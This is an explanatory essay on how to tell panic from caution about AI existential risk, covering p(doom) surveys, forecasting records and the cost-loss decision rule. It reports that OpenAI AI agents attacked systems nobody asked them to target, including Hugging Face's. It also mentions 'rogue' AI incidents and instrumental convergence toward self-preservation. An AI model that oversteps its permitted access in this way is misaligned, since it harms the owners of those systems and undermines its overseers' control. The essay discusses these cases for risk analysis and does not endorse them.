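# Panic and caution about AI risk: how to match the response to the degree of concern

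## What separates panic from caution

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people need intelligence to do, such as writing programs, translating or proving theorems. It has improved fast, and some of the scientists who developed it think that a much more capable version could kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, signed it. Other respected researchers can't see how AI would cause extinction.

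The risk of the worst outcomes from AI, human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, is usually called existential risk. People disagree widely about how large it is, and they accuse those who worry of panic and those who don't of complacency. Both words are mostly used as insults, but they can be given meanings precise enough to argue about.

People in the dispute refer repeatedly to safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and capability research, which is meant to make them more capable. The same company often funds both.

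### What both sides agreed on in 2015

In 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was responding to magazine articles that claimed outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI but the people building it did not. He listed prominent AI researchers who took the danger seriously, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

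He then noticed that the supposed controversy was hard to find. The "skeptics" in the press and the "believers" agreed that a couple of bright people should start on the early parts of the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was perhaps the loudest skeptic, wrote that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off.

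Alexander thought believers and skeptics disagreed about when to begin preparing. He found that the heads of two institutes devoted to the risk expected human-level AI later than the average researcher in a 2014 survey did, so the believers' concern didn't simply come from expecting it sooner. The disagreement came from what would happen after that point. If AI kept improving slowly, people could deal with problems as they appeared. If it improved very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), they would need to have done the work beforehand.

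The request was easy to agree on because it cost almost nothing. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's survey of the field, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk had just added $10 million for research grants.

That agreement still holds on "don't panic" but no longer on "don't ban it". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for a lesser measure, "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have also backed pacing,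 according to the news agency AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

In 2015 sceptics could say that human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and Alexander agreed. But by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman cites this as one reason he gave up his scepticism.

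### Telling the responses apart

Panic is a response driven by fear and not tied to an estimate of the risk. A panicked person ignores the response's downsides and has no rule for when to stop. A cautious person bases the size and timing of the response on an estimate of the risk, considers the response's downsides, and adjusts it as the evidence changes. Complacency, the opposite error to panic, is doing little or nothing without having weighed the risk.

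None of these definitions depends on how drastic the response is. Suppose two people both want a worldwide ban on more capable AI. One puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four (an invented figure), has thought about the medicines a ban would delay, and can name a discovery that would make her drop the demand. The other wants the ban only because he watched a frightening video. He panicked, even if AI turns out to be deadly and he happened to be right. If AI turns out to be harmless, she made a bad estimate but did not panic.

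Inaction can also be either well reasoned or careless. Someone who has read the arguments, found them weak, put the risk at one in ten million and decided what would change his mind can do nothing with a clear conscience. Someone who does nothing because the subject sounds like a film is complacent, although both behave the same way. Even a mild measure can result from panic. A ministry that orders a warning label on every chatbot the morning after a bad headline, without asking what the label would prevent, is not being cautious, though the order does little damage.

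People can decide out of fear and attach a probability afterwards to justify it. One check is to ask whether they would have wanted a weaker response if the probability had been lower. If somebody would demand the same ban at one in a billion as at one in two, the demand doesn't depend on the probability.

In ordinary argument, though, "panic" usually means "you are doing more than the danger warrants", a judgement that depends on the speaker's estimate of the danger, normally a low one. Sociologists who study "moral panics" also define the term as a reaction that exceeds the threat. With street crime or drug use they can at least compare the alarm with a count of victims, though some of them doubt that even this comparison works. There is no such count for an event that has never happened, so calling the response to it "panic" expresses the speaker's belief that the risk is small but offers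 little evidence for it.

Andrea Miotti argued in the magazine Persuasion for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. A sceptic replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that the takeover story is a science-fiction trope, and that AI is more likely to save people from pandemics or asteroids than to wipe them out. The treaty looks like panic on the sceptic's view of the risk and like ordinary prudence on Miotti's, though even then the loss of vaccines would count against it. The same sceptic wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems, which is much more than anyone in Alexander's 2015 essay was asking for.

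### The moral-panic charge

The best-known accusation of panic came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. He argued that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people the new thing will ruin society or the world. He cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects such scares. He said campaigners then use the fear to demand laws, and that some of them stand to profit from those laws.

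Andreessen granted that a moral panic doesn't show there is nothing to be concerned about, and that pointing at a campaigner's motives doesn't refute the campaigner's claims. People who repeat the charge of moral panic often leave out both points. He therefore also argued the merits, and his case there rests on an unqualified claim about what AI is. He says it is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He calls the idea that it might decide to kill people a "category error". If he is right about that, the risk of AI turning on people is near zero and nearly any precaution against it is excessive. The charge of moral panic adds very little to this argument.

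He also asked believers in the danger, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that AI was getting into a danger zone. That is a fair question, and a cautious person ought to have an answer, since caution has to change with the evidence. But the same question applies to the toaster claim. Software does not need to be alive to pursue an objective that nobody gave it, and AI systems have since done things in that direction, as in the incident that moved Dario Amodei in 2026 (described below).

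The same month, Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, called the historical half of the argument sound in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He retold some of the archive's stories, such as the fears that elevators gave people brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies, and the description of the car as a "devil wagon". He thought the current fear felt similar, but more intense and backed by prominent scientists. The charge of panic tends to discourage engaging with the other side, but Ng respected some of the people who disagreed with him, so he felt obliged to keep an open mind and announced that he would go and talk to them. He thought the risk was low but accepted that he might have to revise his estimate.

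Alexander later answered the historical argument on his second blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that although some alarms were false, as everyone already knows, people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin until these had hurt a great many people. To use old scares as evidence about a new one, you would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and he thinks nobody has done this and perhaps nobody can. A list of false alarms can't show it, because whoever compiles one goes looking for false alarms. Alexander noticed the same flaw on his own side. Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, but that story is about as weak as evidence as the devil wagon example.

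A related complaint is that people have warned about each new AI model and each one turned out fine. Alexander replies with a story in an essay also released on the SSC Podcast. A friend wants to take an untested drug, and you tell him it may not be safe. He survives 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500, and each time you advise him to go no higher. By now he considers you a fraud. He takes 1,000 and dies. Your earlier warnings were not failed predictions, because you said only that each dose might be unsafe, and a high enough dose was bound to be. Still, the friend is partly right, because he can't learn anything from your warnings if you never say what dose he would have to survive to reassure you.

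Critics still make this charge. In September 2026, UnHerd published Michael Lind's article *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*.

### Prudence, and a ban with level heads

A more careful version appeared in October 2026, in a Bloomberg editorial that The Korea Times ran as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had withheld a model over safety concerns, Anthropic had conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a departing researcher had said that AI could kill everyone within the decade. The editorial still recommended "prudence more than panic", because several large expert reviews had found no consensus that extinction is likely and newer models often do better on safety tests than older ones. It attributed the recent cases of "rogue" AI mostly to lapses in oversight and engineering, which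 companies can fix with known methods such as sealed test environments and constant monitoring.

The last of these is the strongest, because it is about what went wrong in particular cases. The appeal to consensus is weaker. If experts do not agree that a disaster is likely, they may not agree that it is unlikely either, and a precaution can be justified even against an unlikely harm. The editors seem to accept this. In 2015 a couple of bright people would have been enough, but the editors now want Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, clarify who is liable when a model does harm, and fund research and government testing.

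Yudkowsky and Soares also reject panic, though they are at the most worried end of the debate. On the website for their book, they say they want officials to take the problem seriously, but that panic is not how societies got through the Second World War or the Cold War. They say preventing superintelligence will take "coordination, cooperation, level heads, and mature communication". Sceptics sometimes ask why, if they believe the danger is so great, they haven't started attacking AI researchers. They answer that violence would fail because it would poison the debate and make international agreement harder to reach, and they note that the Unabomber did not reverse industrialisation.

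This is one of the clearest cases of a drastic demand without the features of panic. The people making it have a very high estimate of the risk, and they reject some actions because those actions wouldn't work. Anyone who thinks the estimate is badly wrong, as Amodei does, should dispute the estimate.

Bregman, by contrast, tells his readers that they should panic, though he reasons calmly. He compared the records of two groups of forecasters and found that the sceptics he used to trust had been wrong repeatedly, while the group with alarming forecasts had predicted AI's progress well. He also cites a finding by the research group METR that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the speed-up coming from AI itself. The forecasters' record supports a weaker claim than his title makes, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting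 a catastrophe. But the fear he describes is based on an estimate, so it is closer to alarm than to panic.

### Amodei's rules, and a critic's answer

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable AI models, including Claude, so he is warning about a product he sells. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he set out three rules for discussing the danger.

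His first rule is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the loudest and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash certain. His second rule is to admit uncertainty, since AI may advance more slowly than he expects and some of the risks may never appear. His third is that governments should intervene as narrowly as possible, with simple rules that impose the least burden needed, because regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risk and might be right. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, once there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

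Amodei also warned against complacency. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027. He wrote that a competent adviser would call it perhaps the gravest national security threat in a century, and that it would be "absurd" to shrug at it.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of Amodei's essay but objected strongly to its treatment of people more worried than Amodei. He wrote that the essay uses "doomerism" as a slur, which spares Amodei from answering their arguments. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic interests. He agreed that surgical intervention is nearly always wise, "provided you still do enough to get the job done", but complained that Anthropic had used this sort of reasoning against measures that were already surgical, including SB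 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. He also quoted another critic, Harlan Stewart, who said that the industry had reversed the burden of proof. Stewart argued that developers ought to show that their project will not destroy the world, but instead they ask for definitive proof that it will before they change course.

Mowshowitz conceded that very burdensome measures need better evidence and wider agreement, and that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been a mistake. He and Amodei still disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Waiting for stronger evidence is sensible only if the warning signs come early enough to leave time to act.

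In September 2026, Amodei called for slower growth in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had convinced him. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the software-sharing site Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he reasoned that a more capable group with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Bloomberg's editors instead thought the recent incidents showed faults that engineers know how to repair. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Whether or not a slowdown is right, his change of mind fits the definition of caution quite well, since he had said beforehand that more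 evidence would justify more action.

### Doing too much and doing too little

A response to AI risk can do too much or too little. It does too much when the harm it causes outweighs the protection it provides. It can delay cures by years, divert money and talent from likelier dangers, and lead the public to stop listening when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. It does too little when it allows a harm that a worthwhile precaution would have prevented, and if that harm is extinction, nobody can learn from the mistake. Making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely, so promising to avoid only panic or only complacency isn't enough.

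"Should we be worried about AI?" is a poor question because people with very different views can give the same answer. Someone who wants a few more safety researchers would say yes, as would someone who wants every advanced data centre shut, and the answer sets no limit on what the worried person may do next. People who say no may have worked through the arguments or never looked at them. "Should we panic?" is worse. Bloomberg's editors, Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares would all say no, though their proposals range from disclosure rules to a worldwide prohibition. To find out where they differ, you have to ask each of them how likely catastrophe is and what they would give up to make it less likely.

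## Estimating the risk and how far to trust the estimate

Every estimate of the risk is a personal judgement, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance of one. People weigh the arguments and choose a number that reflects how convincing they find them. This number is informally called p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People use the term differently, depending on what they count as doom and the date by which it would happen.

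How much trust each of these judgements deserves depends partly on whom researchers ask, how they word the question, and whether the people answering have a good record on similar questions.

### The 5% figure

Newspapers have often reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. The number comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. About 18,500 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. They offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would be no more likely than others to reply.

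"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey in which each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. The general version, which 1,321 people answered, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about cases caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI.

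The median (middle) answer was 5% for the general version, 5% with the 100-year limit and 10% for loss of control. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined. But different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the gap is smaller than it looks. On the general version, 47% of people gave 10% or more, compared with 51% on the control version. Because people like round numbers, this four-point difference, which could be partly chance, was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

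The mean answer to the general version was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Using the same data, Kauk (2026) found in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Ten invented answers with a similar distribution would be 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Their median is 5 and their mean is 16.3, and the two highest answers make up nearly three quarters of the total. So a median of 5% doesn't mean that researchers agree on a 5% chance. Many think the danger is negligible, and a sizeable minority think it is enormous.

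The median is better for describing typical opinion. If you have to act and can't tell which respondents are right, there is a better case for using the mean, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability and somebody who says 60% might be right. But a careless answer of 90% raises the mean as much as a considered one, and some respondents were careless. Elsewhere in the survey, about 200 of them gave impossible answers, in which an event became less likely to have happened as the years went by.

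A December 2024 survey, apparently the next round of the same series, had a higher median. According to Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the median was 10%, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected some of the many criticisms of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer, partly because he had to assume for several of them that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The three extinction questions did not require this assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the email invitation,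 as she usually does when strangers ask her to do extra work, and suspected that the people who replied were more junior.

Grace answered several criticisms in October 2025 on the blog of AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. To check for bias from the 85% who never replied, her team looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Mitchell was right about seniority, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only about two thirds as likely to respond, but senior and junior people gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners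 did not dominate the survey.

None of this addresses van Erven's complaint. The survey is decent evidence of what AI researchers say when asked for a number, but most of them had not thought hard about the subject, and nobody asked them to explain how they reached their answers.

### A different question and a different crowd

A more recent survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let researchers answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came top with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). The team offers this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. They also object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge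 of the future and hides their uncertainty.

The 3% and the 5% are compatible, though. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of fake news is nearly certain can sensibly name fake news as their biggest worry. A question about the biggest worry doesn't distinguish that person from a colleague who thinks extinction is impossible, because it mixes up how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, with answers collected in June and July 2024. The 4,260 responses that the team analysed amount to about 4% of the people they invited.

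Asking different people can change the estimate far more than rewording the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it started, on nearly the same question that Grace's team had asked more than two years earlier. The audience had chosen to spend time on the subject. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had also chosen it, as a career, and their median estimate was 25%.

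Self-selection in such groups can work in two ways. People may get worried and then read about AI safety, or read about it and then get worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the field's basic ideas. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The lack of familiarity makes the sceptics' average estimate less informative, because people can't have rejected an argument they haven't met. But a person can know an argument well because they already found it attractive. The sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

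Agreement among estimates doesn't settle much either. Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, Grace's general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human answers. He thinks the models probably repeat what people have already written, including the surveys. Because they were trained on much the same text, their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

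### Superforecasters against experts

Perhaps skilled forecasters should estimate the risk instead of AI experts. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, brought together 88 superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting political and economic events, and 74 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts and 4.75% for the general existential-risk experts.

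The organisers wanted to see whether argument would close the gap, so they gave people a reason to try to persuade one another. After months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. The gap probably comes from how much weight each side gives to a long chain of reasoning about something unprecedented, rather than from a fact that only one side knows. Superforecasters get good results in ordinary forecasting by starting from how often similar things have happened, and no predicted end of the world has happened so far. That habit is sound unless the case really is new, and the two sides disagree about whether AI is a new case.

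The tournament's organisers also tested question wording on college-educated members of the public. When they gave examples of the odds of very rare events before asking about extinction from AI, the estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. People with no feel for the difference between one in a hundred and one in a hundred million will write down something that sounds small. Grace's respondents have more mathematical training, but nobody has shown that they avoid this problem.

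### What kind of doom, and by when

The estimates that circulated in the autumn of 2026 often described different events. The estimates below come from Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
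| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
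| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the estimates of 30.5%, 2.1% and 0.38% and concluded, according to the Irish Times, that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". The estimates differ partly because the forecasters were predicting different things and partly because they disagree. If the 30.5% and the 2.1% were both right, nearly all the danger would have to fall in the 22nd century, and few people believe that.

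The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as its date. Williams gave his 70% for a world that does nothing about the problem. But a reader of Hanania's article pointed out that a forecast may be low because the forecaster expects governments to step in, and that it would be perverse to cite such a forecast as a reason for them not to.

"Existential" also covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human agency, which could happen gradually and without any disaster. Someone who puts extinction at 1% may put the gradual loss of agency at 20%. The word "catastrophic" can also include events that are not existential. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome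 within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A loss of $100 billion would be serious, but the world has been through larger ones.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

So far the estimates have come from asking people. Some come instead from an argument whose conclusion is that disaster is practically impossible, and these have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, described it while considering fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the calculation is sound. The expert might have used the wrong theory, modelled the situation badly or slipped up in the arithmetic. To get the probability you need, you have to count both cases:

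P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe X if the argument is sound (A), and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million. You think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1%. The sound case contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million. The flawed case contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A 1% chance of a flaw isn't a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would face retraction if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

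Marc Andreessen claims that AI is no more able to turn on people than a toaster is, which would make the risk zero. Suppose you think he is 90% likely to be right, and would put the risk at 5% if he is wrong. Then your estimate should be 0.5% rather than zero.

The formula can also lower a high estimate. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as putting the chance of catastrophe at 99%. If his argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is, the total drops to about 81%. The correction hardly changes estimates in the middle. Ord and colleagues give the example of 10% becoming 10.001%. So the formula doesn't help in choosing between Hubinger's 10% and the AI experts' 3%, but it should make people suspicious of an estimate of one in a million.

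The weak point is P(X|not A), which accounts for nearly all of the total in the worked example even though nobody calculated it. If it were also set to one in a million, the total would stay at one in a million. Anyone who wants to make a far-fetched danger look serious can pick a high value for it, so it needs to be justified as much as the other numbers do. Ord and colleagues also suggest reducing its influence by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, since two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong.

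### What a forecasting record is worth

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but many other forecasts about AI can now be checked. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of them with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd found that allowing six to 18 months for what they promised within six would have been fairly accurate.

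He had underestimated the pace of progress himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest error was in pure mathematics, where the median researcher in the December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

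Whether the superforecasters' 0.38% is also far too low depends on how they arrived at it. An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that somebody builds sufficiently powerful AI by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster in 2022 put the first chance at 40% and the second at 1%, which gives 0.4%. If she is now certain that such AI will be built by 2100, her estimate rises only to 1%, unless she also comes to think that such AI is more dangerous.

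She might have reason to, because if AI arrives decades early, there is less time for safety research, and that could raise the danger figure too. But Todd's scoring doesn't test this. His record is a good reason to distrust anyone who was calm because they thought powerful AI was far away, but it gives very little reason to distrust people who expect powerful AI soon and think engineers will be able to control it.

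The pessimists' record needs the same care. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted very fast improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the lost jobs are. Predicting that AI would transform the world was a separate forecast, and there is little evidence for it so far. Predicting a catastrophe is a further forecast. Todd agrees that there has been no large effect on GDP or employment, but says that most forecasters, himself included, didn't expect one by now.

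### The quarrel over p(doom)

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that p(doom) presents vague fears as measurements. They reposted it in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They object that these estimates don't come from a tested method, unlike most figures policymakers see, such as inflation forecasts. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel. But if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for the evidence and ignore the percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one.

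By November 2026, Hubinger's figure had prompted people to offer competing odds, and two writers in Breakthrough Journal had questioned such estimates. They have spent their careers criticizing predictions of environmental doom, and they say they have no expertise in AI. They want people to examine how a disaster would actually happen and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims. They also think that extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which excluded nuclear war as a way for AI to cause extinction because there aren't enough warheads. Hundreds of millions of people would still die in such a war, but a p(doom) that counts only extinction would not include that outcome.

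That last criticism is right, and the remedy is to estimate the chance of hundreds of millions of deaths as well. The charge of false precision is harder to answer. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, an essay from a newsletter on international politics, gives the sensible partial answer that you can put a number on the danger as long as everyone understands that it expresses somebody's confidence and isn't like the odds in a lottery. Geoffrey Hinton did roughly this when he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

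The main reply is that people who refuse to name a probability still rely on one when they decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986 although engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had only rough judgement to draw on, with no large trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Similarly, a government that ignores the risk of extinction from AI is acting as though the probability were too small to matter, and it ought to be able to justify that, just as Narayanan and Kapoor demand that governments justify acting.

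The reply doesn't justify every use of p(doom), however. A decision implies only that the probability lies above or below some level, not that it is 7% rather than 9%, and debating whether Hinton's number is better than Hubinger's is mostly a waste of time. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the reasons matter most, because other people can't check or correct a number given without them.

### Writing down an estimate

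Harford summarises Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry as tying the forecast to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is no use if the forecast is that everybody dies, but it still helps to tie the forecast to something objective and set a deadline.

A usable estimate, with invented numbers, might read: "If governments do no more than they do now, I put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at between 1% and 10%. My range goes as high as 10% because AI agents have already attacked systems they were not supposed to access, and as low as 1% because they did so in tests with the safeguards off. I would raise the estimate if this happened with the safeguards on, and lower it if researchers found a reliable way to check what an AI system is trying to do." Loss of control without mass death would need a separate estimate, since the evidence for it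 is different.

The same person should also forecast some smaller harms, because those forecasts can be publicly proved wrong. The AI forecasting systems in the table belong to a project that includes Tetlock and predicts losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Someone who repeatedly finds that smaller disasters happen more often than they forecast has reason to raise their estimate for the large ones, years before anyone could test that estimate directly.

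The range is wide because the evidence is poor, and splitting the difference would hide that. Often there is no need to narrow it. A precaution worth taking at a 1% risk is also worth taking at 10%, so people can adopt it before they settle where in the range the true risk lies. If a precaution is worth taking at 10% but not at 1%, the next step is to investigate what separates the two estimates, which in this case is whether the safeguards hold.

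## Deciding when a risk is large enough to act on

Whether a precaution is worth taking at a 1% risk depends on what it costs and how much harm it prevents. Meteorologists worked out the arithmetic decades ago, because farmers, airlines and road crews must make yes-or-no decisions from forecasts given as percentages.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a frost would cost a fruit grower an amount L, and she can protect the crop completely by spending C. If she spends it, she is out C whatever the weather does. If she doesn't, she loses L with probability p, which averages out at pL over many nights. Protecting the crop is cheaper when C is less than pL, or, dividing both sides by L, when

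p > C/L

Under the cost-loss rule, protection is worthwhile when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss it would prevent. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives a simple example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%. The model goes back at least to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström, and researchers still use it to evaluate new forecasting systems, as in *GenCast* (2023) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026).

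In practice the thresholds tend to be low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects the few ratios of cost to loss that people had worked out for real decisions: 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A raisin producer who protects the fruit whenever the chance of rain is above 3% will often do so when no rain comes.

Preparing for a risk that doesn't materialize can feel like failure. In *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, Richard Grumm of the US National Weather Service describes a case from December 2008. Forecasters expected three to five inches of snow overnight in central Pennsylvania. If the snow blocked the roads and car parks, one institution there would have to close, at a cost of more than $1 million. Overtime to deal with the snow would cost $3,000 to $4,000, so it was worth paying for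 if the chance of avoiding a closure was more than about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. Only about an inch fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed. Grumm thought it was a good forecast for this institution, since the chance of more than three inches had been roughly 40% (assuming that everything fell as snow).

Most precautions leave some of the danger in place. If a measure removes only a fraction r of the risk, the harm it prevents averages prL, and the rule becomes

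p > C/(rL)

If a disaster would cause a loss (L) of 1,000 and a preventive measure has a cost (C) of 10 in the same units, a measure that removes all of the risk is worth taking when the probability of disaster is above 1%. If the measure removes only 30% of the risk, the probability must be above about 3.3%.

For AI, r may be harder to estimate than p. Nobody has measured how much of the danger an audit law or a safety team removes, and two people who both put the risk at 20% can disagree about a treaty because one expects governments to cheat. Much of the disagreement over AI policy that seems to be about the size of the danger is actually about whether the proposed measure would work.

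### From yes-or-no choices to a graded response

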